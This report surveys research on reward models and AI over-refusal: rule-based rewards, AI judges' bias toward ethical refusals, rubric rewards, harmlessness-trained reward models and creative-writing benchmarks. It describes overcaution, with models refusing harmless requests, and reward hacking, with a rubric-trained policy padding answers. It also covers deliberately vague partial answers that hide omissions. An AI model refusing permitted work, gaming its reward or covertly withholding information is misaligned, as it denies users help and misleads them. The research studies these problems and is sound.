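How much the models over-refused also depended on the test. On XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the model trained on human labels refused only 4.5% of questions, and the model trained with rules refused 0.5%.

### What went wrong with the human instructions

The human-label model in the table was OpenAI's second attempt. The first refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The annotators knew the safety policy well and had detailed instructions for scoring answers from 1 to 7. The instructions also called for diverse answers to each prompt but didn't specify how many harmless prompts should have a refusal among their bad answers.

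Only about a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their answers, so the data contained three times as many refusals that deserved a high score as refusals that deserved a low one. Safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, yet this imbalance was enough to make the model score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. OpenAI fixed the data by replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal, and then trained the model in the table.

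In this failure, the annotators were following the policy rather than being especially sensitive to faults, and the reward model had too few examples showing that a refusal can be a fault. Anthropic's red-teaming data similarly contained few good replies to harmful requests. Training on an AI judge's labels for the same lopsided set of answers would probably have produced a similar reward model.

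Another problem did come from the annotators' judgment. When they ranked answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people in other countries. Mu and colleagues say the instructions were not specific enough, so annotators relied on their own assumptions.

Scoring answers directly avoids the problem of missing examples, because the rules lower the reward whenever the policy refuses a harmless request during training. In tests with a smaller policy, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points. Using the rules without a helpfulness score on the safety-related prompts increased over-refusal only slightly. In the Qwen team's guard-only experiment, by contrast, almost all responses became refusals. OpenAI's rules penalised unsafe answers but also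 specified which requests should be answered.

The method depends heavily on an accurate judge. With the smallest judge, the combined reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons for harmless requests and 5% for requests that called for a brief refusal. With the largest judge, these rates fell to 1.5% and 0.3%. Policies trained with smaller judges also refused more harmless requests. This fits the earlier calculation, in which false alarms, rather than penalties themselves, push a policy towards refusal.

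Mu and colleagues expect rules to work less well for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay. AI judges have similar difficulty scoring creative writing. OpenAI later adopted safe-completion training, which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits.

### AI judges and voters disagree about refusals

Without detailed rules, AI judges have to rely on preferences from their own training, which usually included learning to refuse. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) tested whether this makes them favour refusals. The study used 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, two language models from 2024, judged the same pairs of answers as the human voters. A classifier identified 2,655 ethical refusals, which cite harm or morality, and 3,202 technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as no access to live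 data.

| Judge | Ordinary answers: win | Ethical refusals: win / lose / tie | Technical refusals: win / lose / tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 36% | 8% / 51% / 41% | 16% / 46% / 39% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 59% / 14% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50% | 27% / 58% / 15% | 24% / 66% / 9% |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as with voters. Part of this gap arose because the AI judges declared far fewer ties, which also raised the win rate of ordinary answers. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won about 14% of the time with voters, 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama.

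Pasch also adjusted for the length of the answers, their similarity to the prompt and whether the other answer refused. An ethical refusal then lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with voters, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both voters and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. Voters therefore penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both AI judges did the opposite. This suggests that the judges gave specific credit for ethical caution, since a general tolerance for unhelpful answers would not produce that pattern.

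Both AI judges still preferred ordinary answers to refusals, so a reward model trained on their labels would learn to penalise refusals on average, though less than one trained on the votes. The voters are also a doubtful standard, since Movva and colleagues found that many of the refusals they rejected were replies to toxic requests. In those cases the AI judge may have been right. To show that AI judges encourage over-refusal, the study would need to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

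Pasch's earlier study, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), found that human voters were more forgiving of ethical refusals when the request was highly sensitive, for example because it involved something illegal. They also preferred refusals that were detailed and addressed the request. AI judges seem to share some of these preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that, in pairs on which human annotators disagreed, AI judges favoured refusals that suggested a solution or encouraged the user to get help over those that merely declined. Such judges reward the merits of a refusal, but a policy trained on their choices could learn to attach advice to every refusal.

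Votes show which answer people prefer but not how much a refusal bothers them. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured how refusals affect whether users send another message. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing these cases gives an estimate of the refusal's effect. In 7 of 13 combinations of model and user group, refusals made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. However, users who continue aren't necessarily satisfied, since they may just be retrying the refused request. The results suggest that people do dislike refusals, but how much varies a lot between products, so no single group of voters can define how tolerant of refusals an AI judge should be.

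A developer can also instruct an AI judge to penalize refusals. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer to a harmless prompt was a refusal, and the researchers averaged its verdict with an ordinary reward model's score.

### When the ratings of a rule are spread out

If developers score answers on several rules, they have to decide how much weight each one gets. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, found a simple statistic that might help. They had Llama 3 70B rate answers from the Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF data on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they calculated the entropy of its ratings,

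H = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the share of answers that received the rating z. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The researchers then checked how often each rule gave the higher rating to the answer people had preferred.

Rules with more spread-out ratings (higher entropy) predicted human preferences less well. The correlation was −0.84 on the Anthropic data, −0.96 on the PKU-SafeRLHF data and −0.93 on the two combined. Li and colleagues suggest that the AI judge was closer to guessing on the high-entropy rules. Their method gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the rule's entropy, so a rule whose entropy is one unit higher gets about 61% as much weight. On the safety part of the original RewardBench, this weighting worked better than equal weights.

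The experiment shows that an AI judge applies some safety rules more reliably than others. It didn't test whether clear faults make better training signals than vague merits, because all ten rules concern safety and the human labels come from safety datasets. Each correlation is also based on only ten data points.

A wide spread of ratings also doesn't always mean noise. If a judge spread its originality ratings evenly from low to high and always rated the more original answer higher, the ratings would have maximum entropy and no mistakes. Ratings with zero entropy can be useless, since a judge could produce them by giving every answer the same rating. Li and colleagues prove that training gives almost no weight to a "maximally entropic" rule, but by this they mean a rule that doesn't rate better answers above worse ones. The rule gets almost no weight because it lacks that information, and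 a wide spread of ratings doesn't guarantee the same result.

The weighting method could still give faults more weight than merits if developers applied it to a list containing both. Most answers from a good model contain no slurs, so ratings for slurs would cluster at one end. Ratings for originality might vary widely because some answers really are more original than others. The formula would then reduce the weight of originality even if the judge had measured it well. Li and colleagues did not test such a list.

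### Rubrics that reward what an answer includes

OpenAI wrote a fixed set of propositions for safety, and since 2025 researchers have extended the idea to open-ended questions by generating a separate rubric for every prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a reference answer for each medical or science question and write 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion is weighted by its label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall (a common or serious mistake). An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

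A pitfall is worded so that avoiding it earns points. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important criterion and one pitfall, with a total weight of 3.6. A perfect answer scores 1. A complete answer that falls into the pitfall scores 2.7/3.6, or 0.75. A refusal avoids the pitfall but meets none of the other criteria, so it scores 0.25. Turning the pitfall into a deduction would lower all three scores by the same amount, so it would not affect training. It matters more that a refusal forfeits most of the points.

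Gunjal and colleagues also tried using one generic list of criteria for all prompts, such as being concise and correct. It worked worse than the prompt-specific rubrics because it left out what each question required. In a separate test on HealthBench, which scores medical answers against rubrics written by doctors, a model trained with prompt-specific rubrics scored 35.9%. A model trained on an AI judge's overall rating from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%, or 31.7% if the judge could see a reference answer. Written criteria can therefore teach a model some merits, at least when the merit is including the right facts.

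Such rubrics can give far more weight to merits than to faults. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 32,000 medical and scientific prompts with rubrics from a public collection. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded things an answer should include, and about 9% rewarded avoiding something. Even when the AI judge used in training was accurate, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

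The policy had learned to add more and more content, which is close to the opposite of what critics of RLHF describe. The rubrics had too few criteria against padding and false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the rubrics and this behavior as a correlation, since they did not train a comparison model on rubrics with a different balance of criteria.

When the AI judges made mistakes, they were also usually too generous. On the scientific prompts, GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked criteria as met in 19.8% of its checks and as unmet in 4.4%, compared with the majority verdict of three stronger models. It often gave full credit when an answer satisfied only one part of a criterion or only mentioned the right topic. A policy trained against such a judge learns to mention things without explaining them properly, and has little incentive to refuse.

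Researchers can give faults more weight in several ways. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, cancels all credit for merits if the judge confirms a pitfall. The complete but flawed answer in the example above would then score 0 instead of 0.75. A refusal would also score 0, because it meets none of the positive criteria, so even this severe penalty doesn't favour refusing. One comparison in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) triples the weight of critical criteria and gives a negative weight to criteria that reward needless tests.

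Mu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how weights affect refusals. They tried setting the weights by hand, at equal intervals from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content, which generally caused more over-refusal than fitted weights did. When they multiplied the hand-set weights by ten, the policy became about as safe as the one trained on human labels but refused far fewer harmless requests. As the share of training prompts that called for a refusal grew, the policy became safer but refused more harmless requests.

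## What reward models learn from safety data and from helpfulness data

OpenAI's first safety labels included too few needless refusals, so the reward model hardly penalised them. Tanwar and Atanasova tested how much the training data affect the way reward models score refusals by training the same networks on different parts of one dataset. Reward models trained only on harmlessness data preferred a refusal almost regardless of the request, while those trained only on helpfulness data almost never preferred one. Only the models trained on both had preferences that depended much on the user's request.

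### One dataset, three kinds of reward model

Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, which have a helpfulness half and a harmlessness half. They started from six small language models, three sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and three of the newer SmolLM2 (up to 1.7 billion parameters). They trained each one on the helpfulness half, on the harmlessness half and on the whole dataset, using three random seeds each time, which gave 54 reward models.

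They then tested the models mainly on RewardBench, a general test of reward models from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues' *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024). Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model is right if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Two parts of RewardBench use prompts from XSTest. In 154 pairs, the request is harmful and the better answer is a refusal. In the other 250, the request sounds alarming but is harmless, and the worse answer refuses at least partly. For example, a user who is writing a book asks how to describe an assassination.

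| Training data | Harmful requests: correct | Harmless requests: correct | Harmless requests: preferred the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 36.1% |

The harmless-only models were right on 5.8% of the harmless requests, meaning they scored the refusal above the useful answer in about 94 pairs out of 100. A reward model that had learned nothing about refusals would be right about half the time, so these models had learned to score refusals higher.

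The reward models trained on harmlessness data scored refusals higher almost as often for harmless requests as for harmful ones, so they had not learned to recognise harm. The training data did little to teach this, because nearly every conversation in the harmlessness half came from someone trying to provoke bad behaviour. A network can fit those labels without checking whether the request is dangerous. The helpful-only models also ignored the request, but they scored answers higher than refusals.

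Averaged over the two kinds of request, accuracy is 75% for the mixed models, 52% for the harmless-only models and 51% for the helpful-only models. Tanwar and Atanasova stress that the mixed models often do worse than the specialised ones, which is true when each kind of request is scored separately. A specialised model gets its high score on one kind by having the same preference on both.

The mixed models weren't consistently overcautious either. In another part of RewardBench, which pairs refusals with answers containing dangerous material, they scored the refusal higher in only 41.6% of pairs, compared with 0.2% for the helpful-only models. When the answers contained offensive material instead, the mixed models scored the refusal higher in 87.0% of pairs.

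### Ordinary requests and trick questions

Harmlessness data also changed how the reward models judged harmless requests. RewardBench includes answers to everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, pairing a better answer from a strong language model with a worse one from a weak model. The easy set, for example, pairs GPT-4 Turbo's answers with Alpaca-7B's. The reward models trained only on harmlessness data preferred the weak model's answer in more than four out of five pairs.

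The table compares these results with results on tests built to fool a reward model. In two of them, from the LLMBar collection, the worse answer is well written but responds to a slightly different instruction. The last three tests come from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), where the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four.

| Test | Guessing | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
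|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy | 50% | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| AlpacaEval, hard | 50% | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| AlpacaEval, similar lengths | 50% | 37.5% | 79.1% | 76.7% |
| LLMBar, answer to a related instruction | 50% | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |
| LLMBar, answer to GPT-4's variant of the instruction | 50% | 64.7% | 22.8% | 22.3% |
| Staying on topic (Focus) | 25% | 37.3% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
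| Obeying an exact constraint (Precise IF) | 25% | 26.3% | 23.3% | 22.6% |
| Avoiding factual errors (Factuality) | 25% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% |

The harmless-only models scored 16–18% on the first two tests, far below the 50% expected by chance, so they had evidently learned to penalize something about good answers. Length may be part of it, because these models came closer to 50% on the third test, where the strong and weak models write answers of nearly the same average length. A reward like this would push a policy towards thin answers as well as refusals, which is close to what critics of RLHF describe. But adding the helpfulness data removed the effect completely.

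The order reverses on the trick questions, where the models trained only on harmlessness data do best. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to answers that only look helpful.

The same pattern could arise without any such skill. On the LLMBar test with a related instruction, the harmless-only models scored 24 points above chance and the helpful-only models 27 points below it. This would happen if the harmless-only models penalized surface signs of a helpful answer and the helpful-only models rewarded them. A model that penalizes those signs would choose correctly when the fuller answer is a decoy, but incorrectly when it is the better one. All three kinds of model scored near chance on the test of exact constraints, such as writing without a particular letter, which fits this explanation.

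Decoys can mislead larger reward models too. Starling-RM-34B, one of the best in Lambert and colleagues' comparison, scored only 31.3% on the same LLMBar test. Some later models largely avoid the problem, at least on the Focus test, where Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.4% according to Malik and colleagues. The same model scored 66.3% on exact constraints.

### What joint training keeps and loses

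Tanwar and Atanasova measured what is lost when one model learns both goals, using a score they call behavioural retention. It is the share of items the mixed model judged correctly, out of all the items that at least one of the two specialised models judged correctly. If at least one specialised model was right on 80 of 100 pairs, and the mixed model was right on 48 of those 80, retention would be 0.6.

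The mixed models' retention averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests. Retention was high for simple behaviors, at 0.96 on the hard AlpacaEval pairs and 0.87 on refusing offensive requests, but only 0.24 on the LLMBar test with a related instruction.

Retention counts correct verdicts regardless of how a model reached them. On harmless requests from XSTest, the mixed models register a loss whenever they miss a pair that the helpful-only models got right by favoring answers regardless of the request. On the trick questions, the harmless-only models may have reached many of the lost verdicts by giving full answers low scores. Low retention is therefore weaker evidence of damage than it seems.

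The mixed models' scores were also clustered more tightly around zero, even when their rankings were correct. Smaller gaps between scores matter because halving every gap has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β, which sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference model.

### Neurons that serve both goals

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the neurons responsible for each model's preferences. They averaged every neuron's activation over the relevant training data, picked the most active tenth, and ablated them (set them to zero) while the model scored answers. Ablation lowered the harmless-only models' accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points. It lowered the helpful-only models' accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points but raised their accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 5. They conclude that these neurons promote one goal and often suppress the other.

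Simply damaging the reward model would produce much the same result, because its accuracy would move towards the 50% expected from guessing. Both of the harmless-only models' scores on the XSTest pairs moved in that direction after ablation, with accuracy falling from 98.7% to 71.2% for harmful requests and rising from 5.8% to 32.8% for harmless ones. Ablating randomly chosen neurons had less effect, so the selected neurons do matter, but a gain on the opposing test doesn't prove that they were suppressing anything.

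In the mixed models, ablating the neurons that were important only to the harmless-only models raised accuracy on harmless XSTest requests by 6.2 points and lowered it on harmful requests by 5.0 points. This result is harder to explain as damage, because accuracy on the harmless requests moved further from chance. Those neurons do seem to have pushed the models towards favouring refusals.

The sets of neurons important to the two specialised models overlapped by about 50% (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set), compared with 30% for random sets spread across the layers in the same way. In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while ablating the neurons important to only one specialised model lowered them by at most 1.2 points. Two equally large sets with a 50% overlap share twice as many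 neurons as are unique to either one, which explains some of this difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialised model into the mixed one. They scored each test +1 if the two transplants moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tests was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the two kinds of training had usually given the same neurons opposing effects on accuracy. The average on helpfulness tests was only −0.04, so the evidence of conflict comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tests.

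### From small networks to larger ones

These reward models are tiny by current standards, and all were trained on one dataset that its creators consider flawed. Tanwar and Atanasova did not train any policies, so the experiment shows which responses the reward models scored higher, but not how an assistant trained with them would behave.

The conflict may also shrink as models grow. In the SmolLM2 family, the smallest mixed model correctly predicted 64.4% of held-out labels, about six percentage points below the specialised models of the same size. For the largest, the gap was about one point. The gap did not shrink with size in the GPT-2 family, but Bai and colleagues had earlier found that the conflict shrank with size in Anthropic's much larger models.

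Increasing model size did not make up for missing data, however. When trained only on harmlessness data, the largest SmolLM2 model was right on 4.4% of the harmless XSTest requests. When trained on helpfulness data as well, it was right on 68.1% of them and on 98.1% of the harmful requests.

Lambert and colleagues found all three patterns among public models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On the XSTest pairs, ArmoRM was right on 100% of harmful requests and 87.2% of harmless ones, and Starling-RM-34B on 97.4% and 93.6%. UltraRM-13b leaned towards answering, with 66.2% and 94.8%. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat leaned towards refusing, with 80.5% and 41.6%. It is a chat model trained by direct preference optimization, so its scores were computed from its own probabilities.

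These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the data. The closest comparison is between Zephyr-7b-alpha and Zephyr-7b-beta, which differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. They scored 74.3% and 61.0%, respectively, on RewardBench's safety section. Lambert and colleagues attribute the gap to the removal of refusals from the data.

### Answers between refusing and complying

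The XSTest pairs offer a choice between answering and refusing, but an assistant has other options. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared five types of response: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a related safe topic, a partial answer and a full answer. They studied what users think of each type and whether reward models' scores match those opinions.

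In the user study, 480 people in the United States gave 3,840 ratings. Each participant read a neutral question and a motive to imagine. For "How do vaccines work?", the benign motive was a medical student's assignment and the malicious one was a speech falsely claiming that vaccines are harmful. The participant then read a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings implied by the researchers' regression.

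| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethically appropriate | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with reasons | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

Compared with a full answer, a partial answer lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points and a flat refusal lowered it by 3.5. The ratios were similar for the other ratings, so people disliked partial answers less than half as much as flat refusals. Partial answers had a smaller advantage when the imagined motive was malicious, lowering satisfaction by about 2.1 points, compared with about 3.8 for flat refusals.

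The motive had almost no effect on what participants considered ethical, explaining less than 0.1% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 22% for the type of reply. Participants pretending to plan a disinformation campaign still thought it appropriate for the chatbot to help. Their ratings, like the votes of LMArena users who chose unsafe answers, are a poor guide to when a model should refuse, though the questions were innocuous and participants may not have stayed in role.

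Zheng and colleagues then had five public reward models, and GPT-4o as an AI judge, score all five kinds of reply. They used their own 45 harmless-looking questions and 440 harmful-looking requests, each presented in three versions, with no motive, a benign motive or a malicious motive.

When a harmless-looking question came with a malicious motive, most of the reward models switched from favouring full and partial answers to favouring flat refusals and refusals with reasons. These reward models therefore responded to context, which the harmless-only models of Tanwar and Atanasova barely did. On the harmful-looking requests, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a 13-billion-parameter model from the Tülu project ranked the full answer first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. A policy trained against either of those two would have little incentive to refuse such requests.

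Reward models often ranked partial answers last among the alternatives to full compliance, even though users liked them best. Several ranked the flat refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues think these rankings partly explain why the nine language models they tested seldom gave partial answers, but they did not train any models to check.

A penalty for harmful content can't explain this ranking, because a partial answer leaves out the usable details and so gives a malicious user little more than a refusal does. The reward models may have given extra credit for an explicit refusal. They may also have scored partial answers lower for being vague, as a reward model that favors informative answers should. Vagueness was part of the study's definition of a partial answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies that appear cooperative but are "deliberately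 vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", without admitting that anything is missing. One example reply to a chemistry question mentions only "several chemical reactions under varying temperature conditions".

Users rated partial answers as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, which suggests that many did not notice the omission. They were much less satisfied with redirections, which also offer related information but openly decline the request. Users may therefore have liked partial answers because they contained no explicit refusal. A reward model trained on these ratings could teach a policy to withhold information without saying so. Its answers would then be bland even though it rarely refused.

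## Whether reward models can tell good answers from acceptable ones

The tests so far mostly compare a refusal, an error or a decoy with a better answer. The complaint about RLHF is that reward models do much worse when both answers are sound and one is better written. Several widely used reward models do score close to chance on creative writing, but there is little evidence that they would detect errors in such text much better. Other experiments found that reward models give clear bonuses, often for lists, padding, vague overviews and agreement with the user.

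### Pairs without obvious errors

*Beyond Correctness* introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 preference pairs (1,200 English, 600 Chinese) for writing tasks that range from poems and scripts to cover letters and marketing emails. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

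Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the remaining texts on the 0 to 3 scale introduced earlier, where 3 means creative. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths did not differ too much.

They then tested seven reward models. Four were standard models, which output only a number, and three were generative models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

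| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Standard | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Standard | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

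The standard models average 52.7%, and 14 AI judges given the same pairs average 53.9%. *Beyond Correctness* contrasts these results with scores of 95% on RewardBench to argue that reward models mainly detect errors. It also suggests that a reward model may have to reason in writing to recognise quality.

### How reliable the averages are

Nvidia built AceMath-7B to score mathematical solutions, so its failure on poems and stories is weak evidence about ordinary preference training. Its English scores also match those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B to the decimal place in seven of the eight genres and in the overall average. Scores from two unrelated models would almost never match this closely, so at least one row is probably a copying error. Without these two models, the remaining five scores average 55%.

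RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs. A model that chose at random would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time, so RM-Mistral-7B had clearly learned something that the annotators valued.

*Beyond Correctness* also reports that scores vary widely between genres and takes this as a sign that reward models rely on brittle rules. AceMath, for instance, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that the genre had only 11 pairs and that AceMath got two of them right. Random guessing on 11 pairs would produce scores with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

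The 81.8% that the abstract gives for generative reward models is the best model's score in English. The six generative results average 65%, and the two weaker models average 58%. The best score may also be too high. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 59.8% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on the same benchmark. The 22-point gap between that score and 81.8% is too large to be chance, though different prompts or settings might explain some of it. The paper's own method, which writes a rubric before judging, scored highest at 63.2%.

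Other comparisons don't show a large advantage for generative reward models either. *UniCreative* (2026) reports that its generative reward model agreed with human labels 80.7% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with about 78% for the best standard ones. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) found that standard models did better. They wrote prompts that make clear which style the user wants, such as a terse legal definition or a chatty explanation for teenagers, and collected four responses to each in different styles. On writing tasks, the best standard reward model in their main results picked the fitting response in 67.7% of pairs, and the best generative one in 62.4%. Their generative reward models were general language models given a scoring prompt, so a purpose-built one might do better. Still, the standard models did fairly well at choosing between competent responses when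 the prompt indicated what the user wanted.

Reasoning before answering did not help the AI judges in *Beyond Correctness*. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first, scored 68.7%.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested newer judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders. The judges averaged about 58%, with or without a rubric, and GPT-5.2 scored 53% without one. Many verdicts depended on which text came first. Reversing the order changed which text GPT-5.2 preferred on 46% of pairs, and which DeepSeek-V4-Flash preferred on 62%.

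When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, it is right once and wrong once, so these pairs pull its score towards 50%. On the pairs where each model's verdict stayed the same, DeepSeek-V4-Flash must have agreed with the annotators about 72% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 55%. DeepSeek's low score therefore came largely from its sensitivity to answer order, whereas GPT-5.2 did little better than guessing even when it was consistent.

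### Are reward models better at finding errors?

The drop from 95% on RewardBench to 53% on WritingPreferenceBench can't be attributed to the missing errors alone, because the writing benchmark also has much longer texts, different tasks and labels from different people. A fair test would give the same reward models the same kind of text with the errors left in. *Beyond Correctness* reports no such test, though the responses its filter removed could have supplied the text.

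The benchmark also contains more faulty writing than its description suggests. The rejected texts scored 1.6 on average in English and 1.1 in Chinese, and the annotation guide describes a 1 as a text with significant issues, such as awkward word choice, a rigid template or even the wrong language. Many Chinese pairs therefore set a good text against a weak one, and a reward model that was good at finding faults should have found them easier to judge. Yet the standard models averaged 53% in Chinese and 52% in English, though their training data were probably mostly English.

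General reward models can also be poor at finding faults in writing. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tested how well they judge whether a text meets the detailed requirements of a writing task. On the hardest of its three measures, human annotators scored 79.4 and a small reward model trained for the purpose scored 78.0, while two general-purpose Skywork models scored 32.9 and 45.3. If reward models had mainly learned to detect errors, they should have been better at catching unmet requirements.

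Training data seem to matter more than whether the reward model reasons before scoring. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict an answer's grade from the internal values that a reward model turns into its score. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy with three grades per quality. Each baseline is a chat model of the same size.

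| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.3% | 71.8% | 51.5% |
| Its baseline | 75.6% | 64.1% | 46.5% |
| UltraRM-13B | 48.0% | 69.5% | 47.1% |
| Its baseline | 73.1% | 62.5% | 37.4% |

GPM had its largest lead over the baseline on harmlessness, as critics of RLHF would expect. UltraRM was far worse than its baseline on harmlessness but better on the other two qualities.

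Wang and colleagues also conclude that subtle preferences are harder to capture, because GPM's average accuracy across six qualities fell from 79.6% with two grades to 67.0% with three. But a random guess is less likely to be right with three grades than with two, so accuracy would have fallen even if the finer distinctions were no harder to capture.

### How well a person would score

A score of 55% or 60% is hard to interpret unless we know how often people agree on the same pairs. *Beyond Correctness* reports no agreement rate, and its rule allows pairs on which one of the three annotators disagreed.

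Suppose each reader has a 70% chance of preferring the better text in a typical pair. A majority of three readers will then prefer it 78% of the time, so a reward model that always picked the text most people prefer would score only 78% against the majority's labels. A fourth reader would score 61%, so RM-Mistral-7B's 62.6% would be as good as a person's score.

The real agreement rate is probably higher, since the annotators were trained and the scores had to differ by at least a point. Average scores in the English pairs were far apart, at 2.9 and 1.6. The models that score near 50% are therefore probably failing to detect something that people see, though how much is unknown.

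*EnGRICH* (2026) describes LitBench, a creative-writing test with 2,480 comparisons based on Reddit stories. *Beyond Correctness* objects that Reddit upvotes also reflect popularity and timing, so a high score on LitBench doesn't necessarily mean that a reward model recognises good prose.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This meant they did not have to choose example answers. Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols from which a language model builds text. Reward models based on Llama 3 have about 128,000 of them, and those based on Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

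In all ten models, the scores had a longer tail at the top than at the bottom. One small model scored "LOVE" at 4.6 and slurs and words for violence at about −9.5. Another model from the same developer ranked "freedom" highest and fragments of computer code near the bottom.

The researchers used a list of words that experts had rated from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). In eight of the ten reward models, each extra point raised the reward more among positive words than among negative ones, which would not happen if the models had learned only penalties. Nine models showed this pattern when the question asked for the "best" thing ever.

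The researchers then asked for the worst thing ever. Negative words scored higher, and on average the reward changed more steeply among them than among positive words. Reward models therefore seem to make finer distinctions among answers that suit the question, whether positive or negative. But only five of the ten models showed this reversal.

Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators to pick the better answer, rather than the worse one, may make reward models more sensitive at the positive end. They cite Shafir's experiments on choosing and rejecting, which other researchers have struggled to reproduce. They did not compare reward models trained on the two kinds of question.

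One-word answers provide only limited evidence about whether a reward model can judge quality. Most tokens, such as fragments of code, don't answer the question, so it is unsurprising that a few sensible words stand out. And "love" is not a better answer than "freedom" in the way that one essay can be better than another, so a reward model that scores them very differently may have learned only an arbitrary preference.

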